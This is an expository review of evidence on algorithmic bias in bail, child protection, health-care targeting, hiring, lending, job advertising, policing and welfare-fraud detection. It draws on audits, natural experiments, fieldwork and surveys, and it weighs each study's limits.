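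The organisation of the work also matters. In Kentucky, 433 judges in 120 counties with very different populations made the decisions, and they could reject the advice with a few words. Allegheny's workers sit in one central office, so differences between counties cannot arise. The strongest recommendations there are the default, and workers need permission to reject them. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that a tool without such a default might have different effects.

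Some officials also use their discretion much better than others. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. Albright cites the study's finding that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime.

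Banning judges from overriding the algorithm could therefore eliminate a court's best decisions, but letting every judge override it freely would preserve many bad ones. The court could instead record judges' reasons for overriding and compare the results, although it cannot know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Child-protection workers can also have useful information that a score lacks. In a randomised trial by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, showing workers a risk score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. It also narrowed racial disparities in contact with the agency, though only 4 percent of the children involved with the agency were Black. The trial's later write-up, *Better Together?* (2025), used a language model to analyse notes of workers' discussions. It found suggestive evidence that workers had shifted investigations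 towards children at greater risk of harm, whatever the algorithm predicted.

### Equal scores and unequal risks

Much of this evidence compares people with the same score, which is informative only if the score is calibrated by race. If heavier policing has inflated Black defendants' scores, a judge who treats equal scores identically is too harsh on Black defendants, but comparing people with equal scores would show no gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They estimated that workers were 9 to 10 percent more likely to investigate Black children than white children with the same potential before the tool was introduced, and 6 or 7 percent more likely afterwards. But they had to infer maltreatment from later placements in foster care, so biased removals could distort this comparison too.

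The studies also cover only decisions made after an arrest or a report. If neighbours or teachers report Black families more readily, a screening tool cannot change that, because it only affects which reports lead to an investigation. The Kentucky results do not show what would happen if the state abolished its scores, because judges had access to them before and after the law.

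## Audits of systems in health care, hiring, credit and advertising

Natural experiments depend on a new law or a cut-off that separates similar people, and many systems have neither. An auditor can instead compare a running system's scores, errors or selection rates between groups. An audit can show that a gap exists and, with good access, where it comes from, but usually not whether people would have fared better without the system.

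### What an auditor needs to see

Auditing for discrimination is older than machine learning. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, traces it to the American housing department, which began testing the treatment of minority home buyers and renters in the 1970s. In a later study, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman trained 38 people to bargain for cars at about 150 dealerships, using the same script, similar clothes and similar rented cars. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. Researchers have since run tests online with invented customers, and found that Airbnb hosts accepted 50 percent of enquiries from guests with white-sounding names and 42 percent from guests with African-American-sounding names.

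Such tests detect whether a decision-maker reacts to race. They are less useful for scoring systems that never receive race as an input but can still produce large racial gaps through proxies. Auditors of algorithms therefore mostly compare results, and their access to records limits which results they can compare.

| Comparison between groups | Records needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | Group and decision for each applicant | Groups may differ in ways that matter for the decision |
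| Later outcomes of those selected | Group and outcome for those selected | The average includes people far from the threshold |
| Error rates | Decision and true outcome for everyone | Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done |
| Outcomes at equal scores | Scores as well as outcomes | Outsiders usually see only the decision |

Outsiders can test some products without the owner's help. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from photographs, and found error rates of 21 to 35 percent for darker-skinned women, the highest of any group. But companies can obstruct audits. Airbnb's defences against fake accounts forced researchers studying the site to stop at five cities, and Facebook's terms of service prohibit fake accounts.

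### A health score that predicted spending

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used. The researchers had unusually good access. They knew what the algorithm predicted, and a large academic hospital gave them the scores, the data used to calculate them, and the later costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured.

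The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same scores. By earlier estimates, the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30 percent difference in death rates.

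The algorithm nevertheless did its formal task well. Its label was total medical spending in the following year, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. If R is the score and E means the average, then

E[cost | R, Black] ≈ E[cost | R, white]

E[illness | R, Black] > E[illness | R, white].

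An auditor who checked only whether the score was calibrated for spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

Hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Spending on Black patients was lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and that distrust or doctors' biases may play a part. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor. The algorithm did not use race, but the label it was trained to predict was cost, which reflected unequal care.

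### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues gauged the size of the problem by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A hospital should not expect that result from a better model, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict, and did not move up the sick white patients who were also below the cut-off.

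Retraining the model gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three models that differed only in their labels, and tested them on patients whose records they had held back from training. The table describes the highest-scoring 3 percent of patients under each model.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
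| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected for the programme. The selected patients also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, which matters because the programme is partly meant to save money. It is not obvious which outcome the algorithm should predict. Extra nursing may not help the sickest patients most, although health systems assume that it does.

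The count of illnesses is also an imperfect measure of need, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the sample were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. If doctors missed more of Black patients' conditions, the gap in need was larger than the audit found.

Doctors' discretion corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Drawing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3 percent, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

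The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their study. The company then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that developers can repair label bias when they already have data for a better measure.

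### Fair on average, unequal by job

The hospital audit covered one score used for one purpose, but a hiring vendor may run hundreds of models for different employers, so an auditor has to decide which applicants to compare. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by how they play online games. Their data covered 4,197,168 applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Their agreement with pymetrics allowed the company to remove confidential information from the paper but not to veto its findings.

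The games are supposed to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. Applicants who played more like the staff got higher scores, and those above 0.5 got a recommendation. The models did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications, which the researchers treat as equivalent to rejection because few employers could review thousands of applications by hand.

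Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. The impact ratio was 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold below which American guidance suggests a closer look. The company's own researchers had reached a similar result. But the guidance applies to each job separately, and a hypothetical vendor with two positions shows why that matters.

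| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Position 2 | 280 of 400 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.86 |
| Both together | 320 of 500 (64%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.94 |

Black applicants do slightly better overall because most of them applied for position 2, but this doesn't help those who wanted position 1. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, which could look fair on average.

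A low ratio can also arise by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact only if the difference was statistically significant as well. They calculated

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant by the usual standard. For position 1 it is 3.6 in size. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, it would be only 1.1, and the position would pass.

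They excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and made the test stricter because checking hundreds of positions is bound to produce some false alarms.

| | Selection rate, all positions | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
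| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the tighter test, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants, instead of 82. Those 82 positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI mistakenly gives the 26 percent as the share of applicants. If every group applying to the positions with adverse impact had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

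The cause is uncertain. The games contain no explicit reference to race, and pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from each model before using it. But applicants may differ from the people the company tested the model on. The training method could also reproduce earlier hiring decisions, because it defines a good applicant as someone who plays the games like current employees.

Adverse impact can justify an investigation without proving that an employer broke the law. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not tell whether the games predicted it or whether a fairer test would have worked as well. They also did not know whom the employers ultimately hired.

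Applicants reported their race in only about 40 percent of cases, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they missed some positions with adverse impact. The measured rates could also be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't. The audit applied a US legal standard to all applicants, though only 16 percent were known to live in the United States. The data end in 2022 and come from one vendor, so they are weak evidence about software that reads CVs.

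### Ten applications and no recommendation

The same records include people whom one vendor assessed repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. In 42 cases, more than one company used the same pymetrics model, so an applicant would get an identical score at each. More often, the models differed but used the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days.

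If each decision were independent of the others, the chance of rejection everywhere would be the product of the separate rejection rates:

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ.

At the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, chance alone would lead to rejection from every position for about 3 percent of people who submit four applications and 0.02 percent of those who submit ten. The actual figures were 10 percent and 4 percent. This calculation is too crude to rely on alone because some positions are stricter than others, but the study used each position's own rate and still found more complete rejection than chance predicts.

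Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 percent is about 20 people. They may also be an unusual group, since people who find work stop applying, leaving more of those who are often rejected. A simulation avoids this problem. The company ran 495 models on a random sample of past applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. For each person, the researchers then drew models at random from those the person might plausibly have encountered, judging by where similar applicants had applied. Bringing the rate of complete rejection below 0.1 percent took 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

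Showing that monoculture caused the excess is harder, because employers who judge separately will still tend to agree about a weak applicant. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment were close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. But Kline's team had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which left few weak applicants for the companies to agree about. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often real applicants would face repeated rejection if employers used different vendors.

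### Whether a shared algorithm shuts more people out

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) dispute the inference that repeated rejection leads to exclusion from work. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, Ana, Ben and Cleo. If both firms rank them in that order, the first hires Ana, the second hires Ben, and Cleo is left out. If the second firm's algorithm reverses the order, the firms hire Ana and Cleo, and Ben is left out although he came second on both lists.

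A single shared algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than ninety separate algorithms are to all be biased against it. But the ninety can still leave a whole group without jobs even if none ranks it last, just as the two firms passed over Ben. Hedden and Raghavan show that a shared algorithm is more dangerous under some assumptions, such as that every available algorithm puts one group or another at the bottom, and less dangerous under others. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all the decisions come from one ranking.

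Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the hiring study, argues that people never had a chance if software screened them out everywhere, because no human considered them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance when the season began. They also doubt that human consideration is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job.

They take the loss of information more seriously. Separate algorithms make different mistakes, so one firm may spot a good candidate whom another has missed. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. Firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best, but building such a system may be too expensive. A shared system's mistake about a kind of candidate can also go undetected, because no firm hires one.

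This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, which the hiring study did not measure, but it is less reassuring about who stays unemployed and for how long. Hedden and Raghavan expect any decent algorithm to respond to new credentials and recent job performance, and regard a system that ignores such changes as a caricature. Yet pymetrics scored people on games and reused the results for almost a year, so someone who played badly could gain a qualification during that time without improving their results. A long spell out of work can itself make employers less willing to offer an interview.

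### Mortgages with and without a loan officer

Researchers can compare fintech lenders, which take applications through an online platform, with lenders whose customers may deal with a loan officer. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), in the working paper *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, estimated that discrimination led American lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority mortgage applications from 2009 to 2015. They found no discrimination in fintech lenders' approvals.

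Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers paid higher interest rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. For mortgages that government-sponsored companies turn into securities, the gap was about as large at fintech lenders as at other lenders. For mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the gap was smaller at fintech lenders in 2009–2015 and, for refinancing, in 2018–2019.

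The gap is small for each borrower. The working paper put it at 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) for a first mortgage on a home purchase, or about $158 in the first year on a $200,000 loan.

Software can charge racial groups different prices without using race if it sets prices by how easily customers could shop elsewhere. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found that the office-supply chain Staples offered online discounts in some zip codes, which were richer on average than those without discounts. Most of the variation came from a rule that gave a discount to customers with a competitor's shop within about 20 miles. Mortgage lenders who priced this way would charge more where borrowers had fewer alternatives. Gaps in mortgage rates were largest in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, which fits that explanation but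 does not establish it.

Comparing fintech lenders with traditional lenders does not fully separate the effect of algorithms from that of human decisions. Traditional lenders also use credit scores, and borrowers choose where to apply, so fintech customers may differ from others. Comparing borrowers at equal risk also depends on credit files, which may contain less information about some groups.

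### Job advertisements that cost more to show to women

Some people never apply for a job because they don't hear about it. Amit Datta and colleagues created simulated Google users who differed only in the gender on their settings page. Google showed the men more advertisements from a career-coaching agency that promised large salaries. The researchers could not tell from outside whether the agency had targeted men, the software had predicted that men were more likely to click, or men were cheaper to reach.

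Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic bias?*, identified price as a cause. They analysed a field test of an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was explicitly meant to reach men and women equally, but fewer women than men saw it. Younger women are more expensive to reach because advertisers compete for their attention, so software that tries to get the most from a budget buys the cheaper views. Lambrecht and Tucker found the same pattern on other major platforms.

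Suppose an employer wants to show an advertisement to 50,000 men and 50,000 women, and each view costs 1 cent for a man and 2 cents for a woman. The software buys as many views as it can, at most one per person.

| Budget | Men who see the advertisement | Women who see it |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | 50,000 | 0 |
| €900 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| €1,500 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Real prices vary within each sex, so the division would be less stark. But it could still arise without a prejudiced employer or faulty data, because shampoo companies seeking women's attention can outbid a job advertiser for the same space.

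Price is one of several factors that skew an advertisement's audience. Muhammad Ali and colleagues found that Facebook's predictions of who would respond also skewed it. They added images that software could read but people could not see, and these images still affected who received the advertisements.

With €900, the employer in the example could reach 30,000 men and 30,000 women, but would get 10,000 fewer views in total. The obvious way to do this is to buy a separate campaign for each sex, but targeting a job advertisement by gender may itself be unlawful in the United States.

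## Fieldwork and surveys among officials and the people they judge

Audits and natural experiments mostly start from a finished score. Court records rarely show how the person who entered the answers behind that score settled doubtful ones, or why a judge disregarded the result. Ethnographers try to find out by spending months in an institution watching people work, while other researchers rely on interviews. Christin (2020) argues in *The ethnographer and the algorithm* that ethnography can help explain even opaque algorithms, because a fieldworker can observe what changes when people and institutions start using the software.

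### The officers who fill in the score

In many American courts, the risk score at a bail hearing comes from a pretrial officer, who collects information about people after their arrest and supervises some of them after release. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people about this work. The first 26, in 11 states, were supervisors and data analysts, many of them in places that had won grants to reduce jail populations. The other 48 were in Virginia, where all pretrial agencies use the same score. Most were officers or supervisors, and 16 were public defenders, the lawyers the state pays to represent poor defendants. Riley also visited eight jurisdictions, shadowed officers and attended bail hearings.

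Virginia's pretrial score, which is separate from its sentencing scores, requires an officer to interview the defendant in jail. The officer converts the answers and the defendant's criminal record into points, and the points into a risk level. The risk level and the charge determine whether the recommendation is release or detention.

One question is whether the defendant has a job. An officer told Riley that anyone working 20 hours a week counted as employed, even if they paid no tax on the money. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. Someone who does 25 hours of casual building work a week would be employed or unemployed depending on which officer came to the jail. Officers also differed on "history of drug abuse", because the state's manual gives examples from "the past" without saying how far back that goes. One looked for convictions, counselling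 or failed drug tests. Another relied on conversation, and pointed out that "a while" can mean three days to an addict and two or three years to an officer.

Some officers changed answers on purpose. One said that when a defendant was borderline, they would alter the answers about work and drugs to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the more favourable version.

Officers can also override the recommendation openly by giving written reasons, but state guidelines limit this to 15 percent of cases. An officer can get round the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and adding a note about the defendant's circumstances. Officers' reasons often had little to do with the outcomes the score predicts. One officer thought a homeless person who used heroin every day was safer in jail. Others opposed release for people charged with rape or child sex offences because they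 feared being blamed if something went wrong. One preferred to recommend jail and "let the judge override me". Albright's account of judges who worry about blame also seems to fit lower-ranking officials.

A researcher who had only the court's database would miss much of this.

| What happened | What the records would probably show |
|---|---|
| Jail staff never offered the defendant an interview | The defendant declined, so there is no score |
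| The officer did not count 25 hours of odd jobs | The defendant is unemployed |
| The officer tried out several answers | One set of answers and one score |
| The officer added a worrying note instead of overriding | The officer accepted the recommendation |

Pretrial officers suspected jail staff of the first practice, which saved the staff from having to arrange interviews. The practice can harm defendants, because judges may take a missing score as a sign that the defendant refused to cooperate.

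Kentucky avoids some of these problems by using a score that needs no interview and calculating it in state-run call centres. But officers there still write reports on defendants' finances and drug use, and these reports can sway a judge. In another jurisdiction, where there was no formal way to override the score, the head of pretrial services brought cake to the judges' meetings and attached her staff's own narratives to the case files.

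Riley's study extends the idea of unequal interaction to the stage before a judge sees anything. Questions about steady work are hardest to answer clearly when a defendant has irregular jobs, so poorer people's answers probably depend more on an officer's interpretation. But Riley did not measure how often officers bent the rules, or whether they did so more often against poor or Black defendants. Riley concludes that risk scores are unlikely to guarantee racial or economic equity. The warning is fair, but the interviews cannot establish whether the officers' changes widen or narrow existing gaps, especially since some changes helped defendants.

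### How judges decide when a score counts

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled bail hearings in four large American counties, and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of those counties. A typical hearing lasted about five minutes. One judge said that scores were most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file, because he could go straight to the number.

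Judges also dismissed scores that they disagreed with. One rejected a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Months later, Esthappan watched the same judge interrupt a public defender who was citing a client's low score. The judge ordered detention because the case involved an extended magazine, which holds more ammunition than a standard one.

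Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to legitimise harsh decisions. The judges dreaded news stories about someone they had released, and nobody held them to account for jailing a harmless person. Their own examples support this conclusion only in part. The judge in the crack case departed from the score to be lenient, and another admitted citing scores to justify decisions that a victim opposed, such as releasing a defendant the victim wanted locked up. Albright found something similar in Kentucky, where official advice made leniency easier. The evidence better supports the broader conclusion that judges tend to cite a score when it supports what they already want to do. If so, a better score will not remove biases in the judges' own preferences.

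Christin found similar behaviour in a different occupation. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), she observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, then studied three criminal courts in the United States and one in France. Newsroom managers installed software that counted each article's readers, and they encouraged writers to follow the figures, but some writers avoided looking at them. Many judges and prosecutors likewise ignored risk scores, partly because they distrusted tools made by for-profit companies. In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Christin calls the gap between intended and actual use "decoupling". Staff maintained this gap by stalling, gaming the system or criticising it openly.

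The comparison with newsrooms suggests that professionals generally resist being managed by numbers, whatever they think of a particular score. A defendant may be lucky to get a judge who ignores a biased score. But the more judges differ in whether they use the score, the more the outcome depends on which judge hears the case.

Surveys cover many more judges than fieldwork can, but they are easy to misread. Esthappan cites a national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues in which 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79 percent said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. These figures do not by themselves show that the scores changed many decisions. In the Dane County trial, most decisions matched the recommendation even when the commissioner could not see it.

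### Points for every police stop

*Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017) reports on two and a half years of fieldwork on the Los Angeles police. Brayne interviewed and observed 75 people and rode along in patrol cars and a helicopter. Some divisions adopted new software later than others, so Brayne could see how the work changed.

In one low-income division, a special unit ranked people it called "chronic offenders". A person got five points each for a violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation, plus one point for every contact with the police. One officer gave the example of a man stopped for jaywalking one day and for not using his turn signal the next, who would get two points. Twenty such stops would add as many points as the other four items combined.

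Officers paid more attention to people with high totals and so had more chances to stop them, which raised the totals further. The simulated patrols had the same kind of feedback loop, but Brayne documented a rule that real officers followed. The fieldwork cannot show how much the loop raised anyone's total, or how many of the stops would have happened anyway.

Some officers said the department had adopted the points partly to avoid accusations of targeting people by race. A captain described its quantified methods as "just math". But a total doesn't show how many of its points came from the decision to patrol a neighbourhood heavily. Brayne acknowledges that better data could make officers rely less on stereotypes, and that digital records could help outsiders check on the police.

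The records also covered people the police had never stopped. Officers noted on their cards who was with the person they stopped, and Palantir software linked the stopped person to relatives, lovers, co-workers and cars. One detective checked how often colleagues had searched for a name, reasoning that the police don't keep looking up people who do nothing wrong. But the police search more often for people in neighbourhoods they watch closely, so the detective was treating police attention as evidence of wrongdoing.

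Officers were better placed than residents to resist being tracked. Every patrol car had a device that could report its location every five seconds, but the devices were off because the police union objected. Residents could not switch off the cameras that photographed their licence plates. Brayne's earlier research found that people who have had contact with the criminal justice system tend to avoid hospitals, banks, schools and formal jobs, all of which keep records. People who avoid them can lose medical care and wages, and these losses fall mostly on groups that the police already stop more often.

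In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2020) compared fieldwork from a police department and a criminal court. They found that officials kept their discretion, but that predictive tools had moved it to less visible places, where officials are less accountable for it. The jail interviews that Riley studied are an example.

### Who can get a mistake corrected

People can challenge a wrong record only if they notice it. They then have to document the error, reach someone with the power to correct it, and perhaps pay for an appeal. Small disadvantages at each step add up. Suppose the invented welfare office wrongly records an overpayment for 100 settled households and 100 immigrant ones. At each of the four steps, a settled household has a 90 percent chance of getting through and an immigrant household has a 70 percent chance. The shares that get the mistake corrected are

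Settled: 0.9⁴ = 66%

Immigrant: 0.7⁴ = 24%.

The records still contain 34 false overpayments for settled households and 76 for immigrant households. The office made the same number of mistakes about each group, but next year's model will be trained on more than twice as many false records about immigrants.

Fieldwork offers examples of people failing at each step but doesn't supply the percentages. Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, argues that people affected by an algorithm often don't know it exists, and blames the economic power of the companies that control such systems. Balch presents no new data, but Riley similarly reports that some defendants declined the jail interview because nobody had explained its purpose. Providing documents is harder for casual workers paid in cash, who may have no payslip to show a sceptical officer.

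A central problem in *Automating Inequality* (2018), by the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks, was reaching a human being. Eubanks studied automated benefit applications in Indiana, a system that ranked homeless people for housing in Los Angeles, and Allegheny County's screening tool, and she interviewed both officials and people subject to these systems. Indiana had replaced local caseworkers with online forms and call centres. A family could lose its benefits because a missing document counted as "failure to cooperate", much as a missing score can count against a defendant in Virginia. Eubanks's accounts explain how a family can lose benefits it is entitled to, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people whom a system has served well have less reason to talk to a researcher.

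In court, much depends on having a lawyer. Judges in three of Esthappan's four counties said a shortage of public defenders often left defendants without a lawyer. One judge feared that people who represented themselves did not get a fair result, but could not give them legal advice. Robson (2024) reports that legal advocates at detention hearings in New Jersey find ways to use risk scores to their clients' benefit, even though they oppose the scores. Defendants without a lawyer are unlikely to know how. Even with a lawyer, a low score may not help, as the defendant in the extended-magazine case found.

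Interviews of this kind can identify the obstacles but not show how large they are. To measure the gap between people with different incomes or levels of education, researchers would have to follow people with the same error on file until they won or gave up.

### What people consider fair

Surveys can also measure which algorithms the public would accept. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments with 1,193 American residents. In one, 598 participants read about an algorithm that recommended job applicants for interviews, and in the other, 595 read about one that recommended defendants for release on bail.

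The researchers randomly varied the description of the algorithm. In the "affirmative" version, the algorithm favoured historically marginalised groups. In the "discriminatory" version, it favoured historically privileged ones, and in the "fair" version, it was equally likely to recommend people from any group. A control version gave no information about groups. Participants did not see these labels, and the text did not name a specific group. Participants rated how fair and objective they found the algorithm, and how much they trusted and supported it.

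| | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| "Fair" algorithm | Rated above both the affirmative and the discriminatory one | Rated above both the affirmative and the discriminatory one |
| Affirmative algorithm | Rated above the discriminatory one | Rated about as low as the discriminatory one |
| Who liked the affirmative algorithm more | Liberals | Non-white participants |

In the hiring experiment, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more, but politics did not clearly affect how fair they thought it was, and race made no significant difference. In the bail experiment, responses differed significantly by race but not by politics. Men and women did not differ significantly in either experiment.

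Political and racial divisions were small compared with the agreement between groups. The type of algorithm explained 14 to 24 percent of the variation in ratings, setting aside variation due to other factors. Differences in how political or racial groups rated the types explained only 2 or 3 percent.

Lima and colleagues suggest that people disagree about affirmative algorithms because they disagree about who is marginalised. When asked to name marginalised groups, about 82 percent of participants mentioned racial minorities but only 16 percent mentioned people on low incomes. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to name several of the groups. This fits the explanation but does not establish it, because the researchers did not test whether changing people's beliefs about who is marginalised would change their support for affirmative algorithms.

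Two experiments, one on hiring and one on bail, tested whether prompting people to think about unfairness in these decisions changes their opinions of algorithms. Some participants first read two paragraphs about past and present discrimination in hiring or bail, and then judged how fair those decisions were. Others made that judgement without the paragraphs, and a third group did neither. Neither step significantly changed participants' opinions of the algorithms. In the hiring experiment, the researchers recruited the participants who read the paragraphs a week later than the rest, so that comparison was not fully random. The bail experiment did not have this flaw and gave the same result. Two paragraphs are a weak intervention, however, and personal stories might have more effect.

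The popularity of the "fair" algorithm does not show which mathematical condition a system should meet. Participants learned that it treated groups alike, but not that equal treatment can leave a large gap in outcomes, as it did in the repaired welfare office. Earlier surveys that Lima and colleagues cite compared specific conditions, and preferences varied with the setting. For predicting child maltreatment, people favoured equal true and false positive rates. In another survey, people preferred equal false positive rates for bail, and for loans, people wanted decisions to take account of each applicant's repayment record.

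Opinions about an imagined system may also differ from reactions to a real one. In *Artificial fairness?*, a study of public trust in police algorithms, a fictional officer relied entirely on either an algorithm or experience, although British police would probably combine the two. This study and the one by Lima and colleagues both recruited participants online, and neither sample represents the general public. Participants also risk nothing by calling a hiring algorithm unfair, whereas someone who needs the job may have to accept it to apply.

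## Case reports from benefits, employment services and schools

A case report reconstructs how one institution used one system, drawing on official inquiries, court rulings, internal documents and interviews. It can establish that a mechanism operated, such as a high score leading to an investigation that led to a debt, but not how common that mechanism is, because investigators go where people have complained. Suppose 100 agencies use scores and 10 of them do serious harm. If journalists investigate 8 of those 10 and only 2 of the other 90, 80% of the case reports will describe serious harm, even though only 10% of the agencies caused it.

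Access to records also affects which cases become known. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent two years requesting the welfare-fraud models of European governments. The group contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam handed over its model and the code behind it, so the best-documented fraud model comes from an unusually open city.

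### Rotterdam's search for welfare fraud

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients and investigates some of them each year. From 2017 to 2021, it chose many of the people it investigated with a machine-learning model it had built with help from the consultancy Accenture. Recipients must report changes in their household or finances, and the city said it wanted to find unreported changes before people had been overpaid or underpaid for long. The label "fraud" could therefore cover a range of infractions, much like the overpayments in the invented welfare office.

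The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. About 20 of the inputs concerned language. According to PS News (2023), the city trained the model on 12,707 past investigations. The city had picked some of the people it investigated at random, and others because of anonymous tips or because it was investigating a whole group, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

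This problem, known as selective labels, was visible in the training data. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative dataset would have had about 880. Age was nevertheless the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. The city's random checks could have helped to correct the distortion, but the city mixed them with the other cases.

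Each year the city ranked recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some only had to send in bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of the benefit.

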